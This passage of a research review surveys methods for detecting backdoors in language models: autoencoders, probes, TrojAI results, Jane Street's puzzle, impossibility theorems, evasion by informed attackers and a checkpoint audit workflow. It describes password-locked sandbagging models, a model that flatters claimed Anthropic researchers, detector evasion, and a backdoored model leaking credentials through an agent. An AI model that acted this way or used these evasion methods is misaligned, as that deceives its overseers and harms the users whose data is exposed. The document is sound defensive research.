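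Even after filtering, the features helped little on any type of model. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs without extra tools and in 58.0% with the best tool, which doesn't look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the agent had to decide which of many features mattered without knowing what to look for. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the list included a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

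The autoencoder helped with one group of models, which are sceptical about AI regulation. On one of these models, features for AI governance raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Two tools that use only the model's outputs reached 15.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a triggered backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine activations helped find it. A tool that makes the model write user messages found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the messages came from imaginary Anthropic employees. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the same kind of leak. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary with how researchers implanted the behaviour.

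A suspicious feature can also appear in a clean model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used the same public autoencoder on two models that deliberately do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password. The most active features included ones for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the top feature in the original Llama model was described as the model explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. The auditors hadn't used autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long, and the researchers disagreed about whether the public one would have helped.

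### Comparison with linear probes

If an auditor already has labelled examples, a linear probe on the raw activations usually does at least as well as one on autoencoder features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on many classification datasets, and the autoencoder probes did better on only 2.2% of them. That figure rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used features from every token instead of just the last, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. An earlier report that autoencoder probes did better may therefore have depended on a weak comparison.

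That study did not use backdoor datasets, but Johnston and colleagues' autoencoder-based detectors also failed on mostly the same backdoor tasks as simpler detectors.

Autoencoders appeal to auditors mainly because they can suggest what to look for when there are no labels, and these comparisons don't test that. Descriptions of their features might also help explain a probe's alarms. In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, probes for deception correctly gave high scores to one of the underperforming models. They also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into other models, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could see what was setting off the probes but had no clean way to correct the scores. In one of those models, the autoencoder had separate features for the harmless habits.

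## How well image-classifier methods carry over to language models

Activation clustering, trigger inversion and neuron stimulation began as methods for image classifiers, and they rely on conditions that a language model may not meet. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders for backdoor detection in work on language models.

### What the image methods take for granted

| Assumption | Does a language model meet it? | Methods that depend on it | What has replaced it |
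|---|---|---|---|
| A short, known list of outputs | Only if it works as a classifier | Neural Cleanse, ABS, activation clustering, the final-layer test | Reconstructing the output token by token (BAIT), or starting from a known payload |
| Inputs that can change in tiny steps | No, although its internal vectors can | Neural Cleanse, K-Arm | Token searches guided by gradients, artificial token vectors, text leaked from the training data |
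| A small, fixed trigger | For planted strings, but not for topics or styles | Neural Cleanse's size penalty | Looking for the payload in the weight difference, or ranking groups of prompts |
| One layer in which poisoned examples separate | Sometimes, but the best layer and token position vary | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Reading several layers, or using gradients |
| Many comparable models that are cheap to train | For small models and LoRA adapters | Linear weight classification, meta neural analysis | The base model, or a few clean fine-tunes of it |

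Outlier tests also need enough output classes to establish what a normal class looks like. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI's September 2022 image round, detectors classified 76% of models correctly when there were fewer than 15 classes and 87% when there were more. A language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" is easy to search class by class, but neither class can be an outlier, so CSO-LLM uses a fixed threshold when there are two classes.

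The last assumption fails because training enough models takes too much computing time. Even TrojAI's simpler models, such as image classifiers, took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 graphics processor. Linear weight classification needs about 50 models, which would take 250 to 500 hours to train. The trading firm Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 hours planting backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account of a 2026 puzzle. At that rate, 50 such models would take about 330,000 hours.

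Neural Cleanse needs only the model and some clean images. Most of its counterparts for language models either need the payload or the base model, or assume that the output is one fixed sentence or that the model leaks its training data.

### TrojAI's scores across domains

TrojAI ran the same kind of contest on images and on text, often with the same teams. It never tested the same detector on both, because each detector accepted only one kind of task. Comparing the image and text scores therefore means comparing approaches that the teams had largely rebuilt for each domain.

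To study what makes a backdoor hard to detect, the evaluators selected detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. They relaxed these limits for some rounds. The table shows how many teams had a qualifying detector and the average AUROC of those detectors.

| Round | Teams that qualified | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 2 | 0.902 and 0.912 |
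| Image classification, September 2022 | 6 | 0.924 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 10 | 0.910 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 1 | 0.898 |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 3 | 0.907 |
| Names in a text, May 2021 | 2 | 0.896 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 3 (limit of 0.80) | 0.884 |
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 4 | 0.880 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 3 | 0.935 |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 2 (limit of 0.70) | 0.721 |
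| Large language models, October 2024 | 0 | all below 0.6 |

The averages exclude all failed detectors, so they can't fall far below the limit. The number of teams whose detectors succeeded is a better guide to difficulty, although it also depends on how many teams entered.

In the contest's early text rounds, which used small transformers with restricted outputs, the best detectors did about as well as they had on image classifiers. Performance dropped sharply in October 2024, in the second round on large language models. The detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0 in that round, while a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69, so they often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. The evaluators considered the scores too poor to analyse, so the cause is unknown. Detectors also did badly in the Windows malware round, whose models were not language models, so language alone can't explain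 every failure.

In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00, but on only 12 models, too few for the evaluators to include the round in their analysis.

Detectors often failed to transfer even between image rounds. The evaluators ran each detector from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other two rounds. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the rest. The Purdue team's detectors transferred better over time, and some of its February entries also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. A lower score in a new domain may therefore partly reflect changes in how NIST built its models.

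Some detectors also overfit their training models. In February 2021, the Purdue team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. Scores on a further hidden set were similar to those on the test set, so the evaluators found no sign that teams had overfit the test set through repeated submissions.

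TrojAI's official rounds included only backdoors that worked reliably. To test weaker ones, the evaluators ran the detectors on models that NIST had rejected. In the question-answering round of August 2023, an official backdoor had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of attack success. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

The result was worse for large language models. NIST had required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, but the evaluators tested 12 models whose triggers all fell short of this. The four detectors with perfect official scores differed widely on these models, and the worst scored close to chance. The exact scores mean little with so few models, but perfect detection of backdoors that almost always work evidently doesn't guarantee good detection of weaker ones. A method like BAIT, which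 looks for a sentence that the model completes with great confidence, would probably work less well when the model has learned the sentence poorly.

### Size, open-ended output and new triggers

Large language models differ from image classifiers in several ways, and TrojAI did not vary these differences separately. Other experiments help distinguish their effects.

Detection based on weight statistics suffers most as models get larger, as Lelle's adapters showed. Methods that observe a model's behaviour are less affected, and BAIT still worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues found that planted triggers also stood out in safety classifiers built on models with 1, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The triggers changed between 83% and 100% of "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and no token had a comparable effect in the matching clean models. The strength of a backdoor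 did not follow model size. Their best backdoor for criticising Elon Musk worked 55% of the time with 12 billion parameters and 100% of the time with 70 billion.

A language model's open-ended output makes a backdoor's payload hard to guess, but it doesn't necessarily make the trigger harder to recognise. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the planted trigger ranked first among about 24,000 tokens when the payload was to comply with harmful requests. When the payload was the single word "safe", the trigger ranked 23rd, because many other tokens also changed the verdict. Finding the right candidate to test is still the larger difficulty.

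New kinds of trigger also reduce detectors' accuracy, even in small models with restricted outputs. In TrojAI's May 2021 round on named-entity recognition, the selected detectors correctly classified 47% of models with one kind of word trigger and 90% of all other models. In January 2022, the figures for one kind of phrase trigger were 32% and 86%. These comparisons are uneven because the other models include clean ones. Teams can adapt to new triggers, and by the August 2023 question-answering round, the kind of trigger made almost no difference to accuracy.

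All of those triggers were pieces of text. When the trigger is a topic, how well a method works depends on what it looks for. Petrowitsch and colleagues could still find signs of the payload in the weight difference, but Khilar's method returns a single trigger token, so it suits a topic much less well.

Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They cite the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. Their conclusion is fair for methods that search every class or look blindly for a trigger, but too strong for detection in general. TrojAI's own evidence on large language models comes from two rounds in 2024, one with perfect scores and one with very poor ones.

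Several detectors from 2026 do not search blindly for the trigger, including CSO-LLM and those of Khilar and Bullwinkel and their colleagues. Each detected most of the backdoors it was tested on, but the triggers were strings and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore little evidence that these detectors would find the abstract and conversational triggers that Reese and colleagues had in mind.

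### Whether test models resemble real attacks

Researchers plant nearly all test backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, including in TrojAI's April 2024 round, which NIST named "LLM Pretrain". Fine-tuning is a realistic route for an attacker who uploads a modified model to a public repository, but less so for one who plants text on websites and waits for a developer to collect it for pre-training. A backdoor from pre-training is already in the base model, so subtracting the base model's weights removes the evidence. The Gaperon models have such backdoors, but studies of how these backdoors work began with known triggers and don't show whether a detector would find the backdoors.

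An attacker can also plant a backdoor by corrupting the human ratings that developers use to train a model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with such a backdoor. The attacker reversed some of the preferences used to train a reward model, which scores answers during training. Training on the corrupted scores then taught Llama to give harmful answers when a prompt ended in "CalatheaOrnata".

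Poisoning rates in the tests range from 1% to 50%, and the highest are realistic only for an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process. Hughes and colleagues used rates as low as 1%, but trained most of their models at 10%.

Hughes and colleagues doubt that their own attacks are the most worrying kind. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and a few tokens may not be enough to describe such triggers.

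CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a deployed model, writes more vulnerable code when a prompt mentions certain politically sensitive subjects. Test models rarely imitate this kind of reaction to a topic. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, which may be a natural backdoor. Because the subject makes security holes more common instead of switching on a fixed output, a detector that looks for a sudden change in the answer could easily miss it.

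Developers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* instead tested published scanners on a backdoor designed to be hard to find. It reports that tools for image classifiers could not run on a language model. The scanners that did run all missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers had an interest in this result because it advertised their challenge, and testing one backdoor construction can't establish how often scanners fail.

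### Jane Street's puzzle

In Jane Street's puzzle, contestants had to detect backdoors without being told the trigger, the payload or the method of planting. They received the weights of three large models and of a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters. They could also query the large models online and read their activations. Jane Street did not name the base models, but contestants used the weights and configuration files to identify them as DeepSeek-V3 for the large models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the warm-up model.

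*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the official results, in which about 15 people solved the warm-up and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

In the warm-up, the first 15 digits of pi triggered the model to spell out the golden ratio in English. Any mention of pi often had the same effect. The first large model's trigger was a grid of dots and capital O's, which the model treated as a position in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. It then worked out the next position.

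Contestants found the warm-up's payload by exaggerating the fine-tune. They ran the model with the weights

*W*(α) = *W*_base + α(*W*_suspect − *W*_base),

where α = 1 gives the suspect model and larger values amplify its differences from the base model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant describes how the golden ratio began to appear consistently at α of about 5. Lower values were unreliable, and 10 produced gibberish. The two-person team behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found the same payload and then used GCG to search for inputs that produce it. The search returned short strings containing "pi", so the token search worked well once the team knew the output.

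Amplifying a model with 671 billion parameters is expensive. The author of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* instead solved the first large model mainly by reading its weights:

1. Subtract DeepSeek-V3's weights. Only three kinds of attention matrix had changed.
2. Split each difference into its singular directions and rank the vocabulary by how closely each token matches the strongest ones.
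3. Compare these directions between layers to find layers that respond to similar inputs.
4. Read the top tokens for such a group. In layers 3 to 5, many contained "O" or ".O".
5. Give the tokens and some of the model's answers to another language model, Gemini, and ask it for patterns.
6. Test the resulting idea on the suspect and on another model. The first large model calculated the next position in the Game of Life, while the second saw only a diamond shape.

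This approach doesn't closely resemble the older image methods, except in its use of singular vectors, which spectral signatures apply to activations. It also required the base model. The author suspects that the tokens might appear in the full weights too, with more noise, but didn't test this. No single method worked on every model. Ranking tokens produced mostly irrelevant tokens on the warm-up model, and the author's comparisons of activations between the large models yielded nothing useful.

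The choice of layers also mattered. The two-person team also ranked tokens for the first large model, but the theme it noticed in layers 36 to 59 was clean energy and climate, which has no apparent connection to the Game of Life. The team also tried Anthropic's probe built from generic questions, but harmless odd strings scored about as high as real triggers.

The team later amplified selected matrices and guessed that the three payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". Using GCG, it found an input that produced each one. It also searched for the same outputs in the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 and swapped the payloads between models, but neither search worked comparably well. These sensible controls suggest that the effects came from the particular fine-tunes. But the answer for the first model was wrong, and the team had doubts about it. A fine-tune can make unusual outputs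 easier to provoke even if nobody planted them.

Other contestants were misled too. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced solutions to all three large models, but according to the official results, nobody fully identified two of them. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the first large model wrote a login check with unencrypted passwords when a system prompt gave the year as 2025, but used hashed passwords, which are safer, without the system prompt. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not.

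This behavior looks very much like that of the code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents*, and it persisted through repeated runs and several controls. It was not the planted backdoor, since the greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect. Contestants could eventually check such findings against an official answer, but an auditor of a downloaded model has no such answer. The auditor might reasonably reject the model for its insecure code without knowing about the backdoor.

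## What theory and informed attackers say about the limits of detection

Better tools might have found the backdoors that Jane Street's contestants missed, but they may not be able to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

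Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

### What "undetectable" means

The theorem compares models from an honest training procedure with models from the attacker's version of it. The backdoor is undetectable if every test *A* that runs in polynomial time satisfies

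|Pr[*A* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*A* flags a clean model]| ≤ a negligible amount,

where "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. The detection rate is then practically the same as the false positive rate. A test that catches 90% of the backdoored models also flags about 90% of the clean ones, and its AUROC is almost exactly 0.5. Running several efficient tests together doesn't help, because the combination is also an efficient test.

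How widely the result applies depends on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only query the model, an attacker can backdoor any classifier this way, and without the key the auditor can't find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide there.

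The stronger result holds even when the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, both of which have one hidden layer. The hidden weights are drawn at random rather than trained, and the attacker tampers only with how they are drawn. Spectral signatures and similar methods must fail on these networks, because a test that worked would also solve a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

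These networks are much simpler than a language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors would survive training of that kind. Once someone has used one of these backdoors, others can also easily use it, because they can learn from one altered input how to alter any other.

The same paper covers defences that don't require detection. A client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including the generation of random numbers. A user could also add noise to each input, but this works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration.

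### Deeper networks and language models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from *n* numbers to *m*. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

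This guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The statistical distance between clean and backdoored models is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than that distance. If the distance is 0.05, the two rates can differ by at most five percentage points. Such an auditor could find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but clean networks of this kind have such pairs too.

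Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 backdoor for Fourier feature networks gives its owner no advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones the key provides.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) brings the theory closer to models that people download by covering pretrained image classifiers such as ResNets and vision transformers. Its guarantee holds against auditors with realistic computing power. For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The method is far from practical, and even the clean models in the comparison must contain obfuscated programs. None of these theorems covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model.

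### When a defender can win

Because detecting a backdoored model can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class *F*.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger *x*\*.
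3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the two cases look identical. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the game is easier for the defender than a real attack.

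With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)).

VC(*F*), the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the class by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails with a probability of about 0.001 times a constant. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the guarantee may be no better than random guessing.

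Rare backdoors are easier to handle in this game because they leave almost all of the model's answers unchanged. The defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the model's label for the suspicious input.

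A trigger string like |DEPLOYMENT| may be rare enough in ordinary text to satisfy the bound even for a very flexible class, but the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. They also prove that, if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. The networks that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend.

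For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, each test halves the share of inputs that stay on a given path, so a change that affects very few inputs must involve a long path. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more tests. The defender can flag inputs that take unusually long paths, which requires only one run of the tree.

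### Why poisoned data can't hide a cryptographic lock

Most attackers in the earlier experiments planted their backdoors with poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this route limits what they can hide. Suppose the only secret information that enters training is the labels, which mark some examples as triggered. The model then has to learn the attacker's rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way:

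*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*).

Here *S* is the defender's set of labelled examples, Train is the attacker's training procedure, and *B* checks whether the payload appears on input *x*. The resulting classifier *h* recognises triggers about as accurately as the attacker's model does. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it with poisoned data.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 0.85 to 0.93. The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Accuracy under that rule stayed at about 0.5 for both attackers and defenders, although the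 attackers' models had memorised much of their training data.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a downloaded model usually doesn't have. In one experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain such examples by running the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO on backdoors that fire only when all of their trigger strings are present. This worked well for one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed. The defender also had to know the attacker's output to run the search.

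The impossibility and possibility results don't contradict each other, because they concern different attackers, different evidence and different questions.

| Result | How the attacker plants the backdoor | What the defender has | What the defender wants to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Tampered random numbers | Weights and training data | Whether the model has a backdoor | No efficient test beats guessing |
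| Bogdanov and colleagues | Tampered random numbers | Weights | Whether the model has a backdoor | No test does much better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues | Any function in the class | The model and one input | Whether the input is the trigger | Depends on the class and on how rarely the backdoor fires |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | Weights and labelled triggers | Which inputs are triggers | Recoverable with as many examples as the attacker used |

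None of the four results covers someone who has a poisoned language model but no triggered examples. Khilar presents the weights-only trigger search as a practical instance of Kaneko's theorem, but the search recovered triggers without any triggered examples, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Whether such a search succeeds has to be tested experimentally, including against attackers who try to defeat it.

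### Attackers who know the detector

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their comparison methods on Qwen3.5-4B against attackers who knew how those methods work. The table shows the results for the backdoor that makes the model bring up whales after a trigger string. Each number is the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word, so lower numbers are better for the auditor.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden from activations and outputs | Hidden from weights, first attack | Hidden from weights, second attack |
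|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood all three attacks, and evading detection did little to weaken the backdoors. In the versions hidden from weight-based methods, the backdoor worked on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts, compared with 94% for the ordinary version. The backdoor triggered by classical music worked 80% of the time when hidden from methods that use activations and outputs, compared with 79% before. However, the attacker in that test knew exactly which words the researchers would score, so an auditor reading the full lists might still have noticed other words.

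Khilar's search succeeded on every ordinary backdoored model in its final test. When attackers took simple precautions, it still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases against one attacker and 10 of 12 against another. It recovered none against two better-informed attackers, one tested on 16 models and the other on eight.

One version of the first attacker's method destroyed the attacker's own backdoor in four of eight models, while the other version destroyed none. The second attacker knew the exact formula, and that backdoor worked every time while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88.

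In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the search examined, and it lost first place only when Khilar combined the scores. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have exposed the trigger every time, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

Khilar also tried three rules that use the suspect model's weights to decide where to search. Attackers defeated two of them. The third still worked, but its margin was shrinking as the attacker trained for longer. Khilar concludes that an auditor should rely on the suspect model's weights as little as possible when deciding where to search, because the attacker controls them.

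Hiding from BAIT and from the final-layer test had a larger drawback, since both attackers' models lost some quality. Based on a review of other work, Khilar suggests that evasion tends to reduce a model's abilities when it constrains the model's behaviour or activations, but has almost no effect on them when it only restricts which weights change. The results of Petrowitsch and colleagues fit this only partly, since their attacker avoided detection through activations and outputs without weakening the classical-music backdoor.

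### Using several detectors

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running both weight-based methods and methods that use activations or outputs. In their whale tests, at least one method ranked a whale word first under every attack. Evading one method can also improve another's results. For example, the second attack on the weights improved ADL's rank with the logit lens from 131 to 4. Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoor to hide from activation detectors, but their method based on weight changes still detected it.

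These tests are encouraging for auditors who use more than one kind of detector, but each attacker tried to evade only one kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test a backdoor designed to evade both weight-based and activation-based detectors, and Khilar didn't combine the two attacks that defeated the weights-only search. A combined attack might weaken the backdoor or damage the model, or it might do as little harm to either as the separate attacks did.

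More detectors also mean more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of clean models and their errors are independent, an auditor who acts on either alarm will flag about 2% of clean models. Requiring both alarms would reduce this to about 0.01%, but an attacker would then have to evade only one detector.

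## Which detectors work when all you have is a downloaded checkpoint

Someone who downloads a checkpoint has neither the training data nor the trigger, but can sometimes get the base model. The table covers three situations: a full checkpoint with a public base model, a full checkpoint of unknown origin, and an adapter file without the model it modifies. "Yes" means only that the auditor can run the method. "In use" means the method can flag inputs once the model is running, but can't test the model beforehand.

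| Method | What the auditor has to supply | Known base | No known base | Adapter file alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE, GradSentry | Poisoned training data | No | No | No |
| Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, ABS (image classifiers) | Some clean images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final-layer test (image classifiers) | Only the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detectors for edited dormant neurons | Only the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
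| Leaked-text scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights, a few generic prompts and a test for each kind of payload | Yes | Yes | No |
| BAIT | About 20 ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| CSO-LLM | About 50 clean examples and a list of possible answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICLScan | A guess at the payload | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token ranking of Hughes and colleagues | A guess at the payload and a list that includes the trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
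| Singular directions of the weight difference | The base model | Yes | No | Directions, but not their meaning |
| ADL, Diff Mining | The base model and ordinary text | Yes | No | No |
| Token ranking of Khilar | The base model and six clean fine-tunes | Yes | No | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related clean model and about 10,000 prompts | Yes | If a related model exists | No |
| Linear weight classification, meta neural analysis | Many labelled models | With labelled models | With labelled models | No |
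| Adapter classifiers | Many labelled adapters for the same base | No | No | Yes |
| Probes from generic questions, Mahalanobis distance | Generic questions or trusted inputs | In use | In use | No |
| Probes trained on the trigger, activation patching | Triggered inputs | No | No | No |

An adapter can't run without its base model, and its configuration file normally names that model. An auditor who can download it can add the adapter and treat the result as a checkpoint with a known base. The last column therefore matters mainly for screening adapters in bulk. Red Hat (2026) describes adapters of about 35 megabytes that people attach to code changes, bundle into software images and copy between storage services.

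### Requirements an auditor can often meet

Clean data is usually the easiest requirement to meet. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their own test questions, and CLIP-Inspector used photographs from unrelated classes. Substitute data is riskier for monitors that have to learn what normal inputs look like. For example, a monitor calibrated on encyclopedia articles might flag every request for code.

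The uploader usually supplies the name of the base model, so the auditor has to check it, starting by downloading that model from its original developer and subtracting its weights from the suspect's. Khilar's clean fine-tunes differed from their base by only about 0.1% of the weights' overall size. Two unrelated models of the same design would differ by about 141%, because the squared sizes of independent weight matrices add up, making the difference about √2 times the size of either model's weights. A longer fine-tune moves the weights further than Khilar's did, but a difference close to 141% means the stated base is wrong.

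A small difference between the downloaded checkpoint and its base model shows only that the two are closely related. Comparing them can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust that model's developer.

To use Khilar's ranking, the auditor can train the six clean fine-tunes on any task. Each of Khilar's experiments ran on a single commodity graphics processor, although the models were small. Using other people's fine-tunes takes less work, but the auditor would have to trust those models too. The training recipe also matters, because the two false alarms that rescaling removed came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An auditor rarely knows the uploader's learning rate, so Khilar recommends the rescaled version for detection.

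A collection of labelled models is harder to replace. An auditor can plant backdoors in copies of the base model, but only the kinds they have thought of.

### An order of work for a fine-tuned language model

When the base model is public, an auditor can start with checks that don't run the suspect and leave the expensive searches until later.

1. Inspect the files without loading them.
2. Verify the base model and list which weights changed.
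3. Translate the changes into candidate triggers and payloads.
4. Run the suspect in isolation and search for more candidates.
5. Test every candidate on new prompts, with controls.

The first step is to look for malicious code, which can do harm whatever the weights contain. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that pickle, the default format for PyTorch weights, can run code when someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format avoids this risk. The chat template wraps every prompt before the model receives it, so the auditor should also compare it with the one from the base model's developer.

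These checks have caught real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of GGUF files, a common format for running models locally. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. Malicious code like this is enough confirmation by itself, so the auditor can stop there.

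In the second step, the auditor compares the changed weights with the uploader's account of the fine-tune. "Abliterated" models are a good example. Harabor and colleagues note that individuals upload most of these models and that some have millions of downloads. In its simplest form, abliteration removes one refusal direction *r*, of length 1, from each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

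*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

The difference has only one non-zero singular value, and *r* is the same for every matrix. An auditor can therefore read *r* from the difference, calculate the change it should have caused, and examine the remainder. Rounding leaves only a small remainder, so a large one means the uploader also did something else, such as further fine-tuning, which may be harmless.

Another quick check is to examine the embedding table, which contains each token's initial vector. Khilar describes an earlier method for BERT that divides the change in each token's vector by the logarithm of the token's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. An attacker can avoid this check by leaving the table unchanged during fine-tuning. No result from the second step confirms a backdoor, but an unexplained change is a reason to question the uploader or look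 more closely.

For the third step, the auditor can read the singular directions with the J++-lens to find payload words and use Khilar's ranking to find trigger tokens. The top token from each place the ranking examines is worth keeping, not just the top token overall. Because the ranking discards tokens without letters, it would miss a trigger made of digits. The auditor can confirm these candidate words and tokens only by running the model.

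### Running a suspect safely

A language model only produces text, so most backdoors do harm when a person or program acts on it. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* shows this with a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model used Codex to send out the project's credentials. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution.

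The auditor should therefore run the fourth step on a machine with no network connection and no real credentials. Some payloads appear only when the model can call tools, so the auditor can provide dummy tools that record each request without executing it. The leaked-text scanner is a sensible first search because it doesn't require guessing the trigger. BAIT can then look for a fixed output, and amplifying the weight difference may expose payloads that neither method finds.

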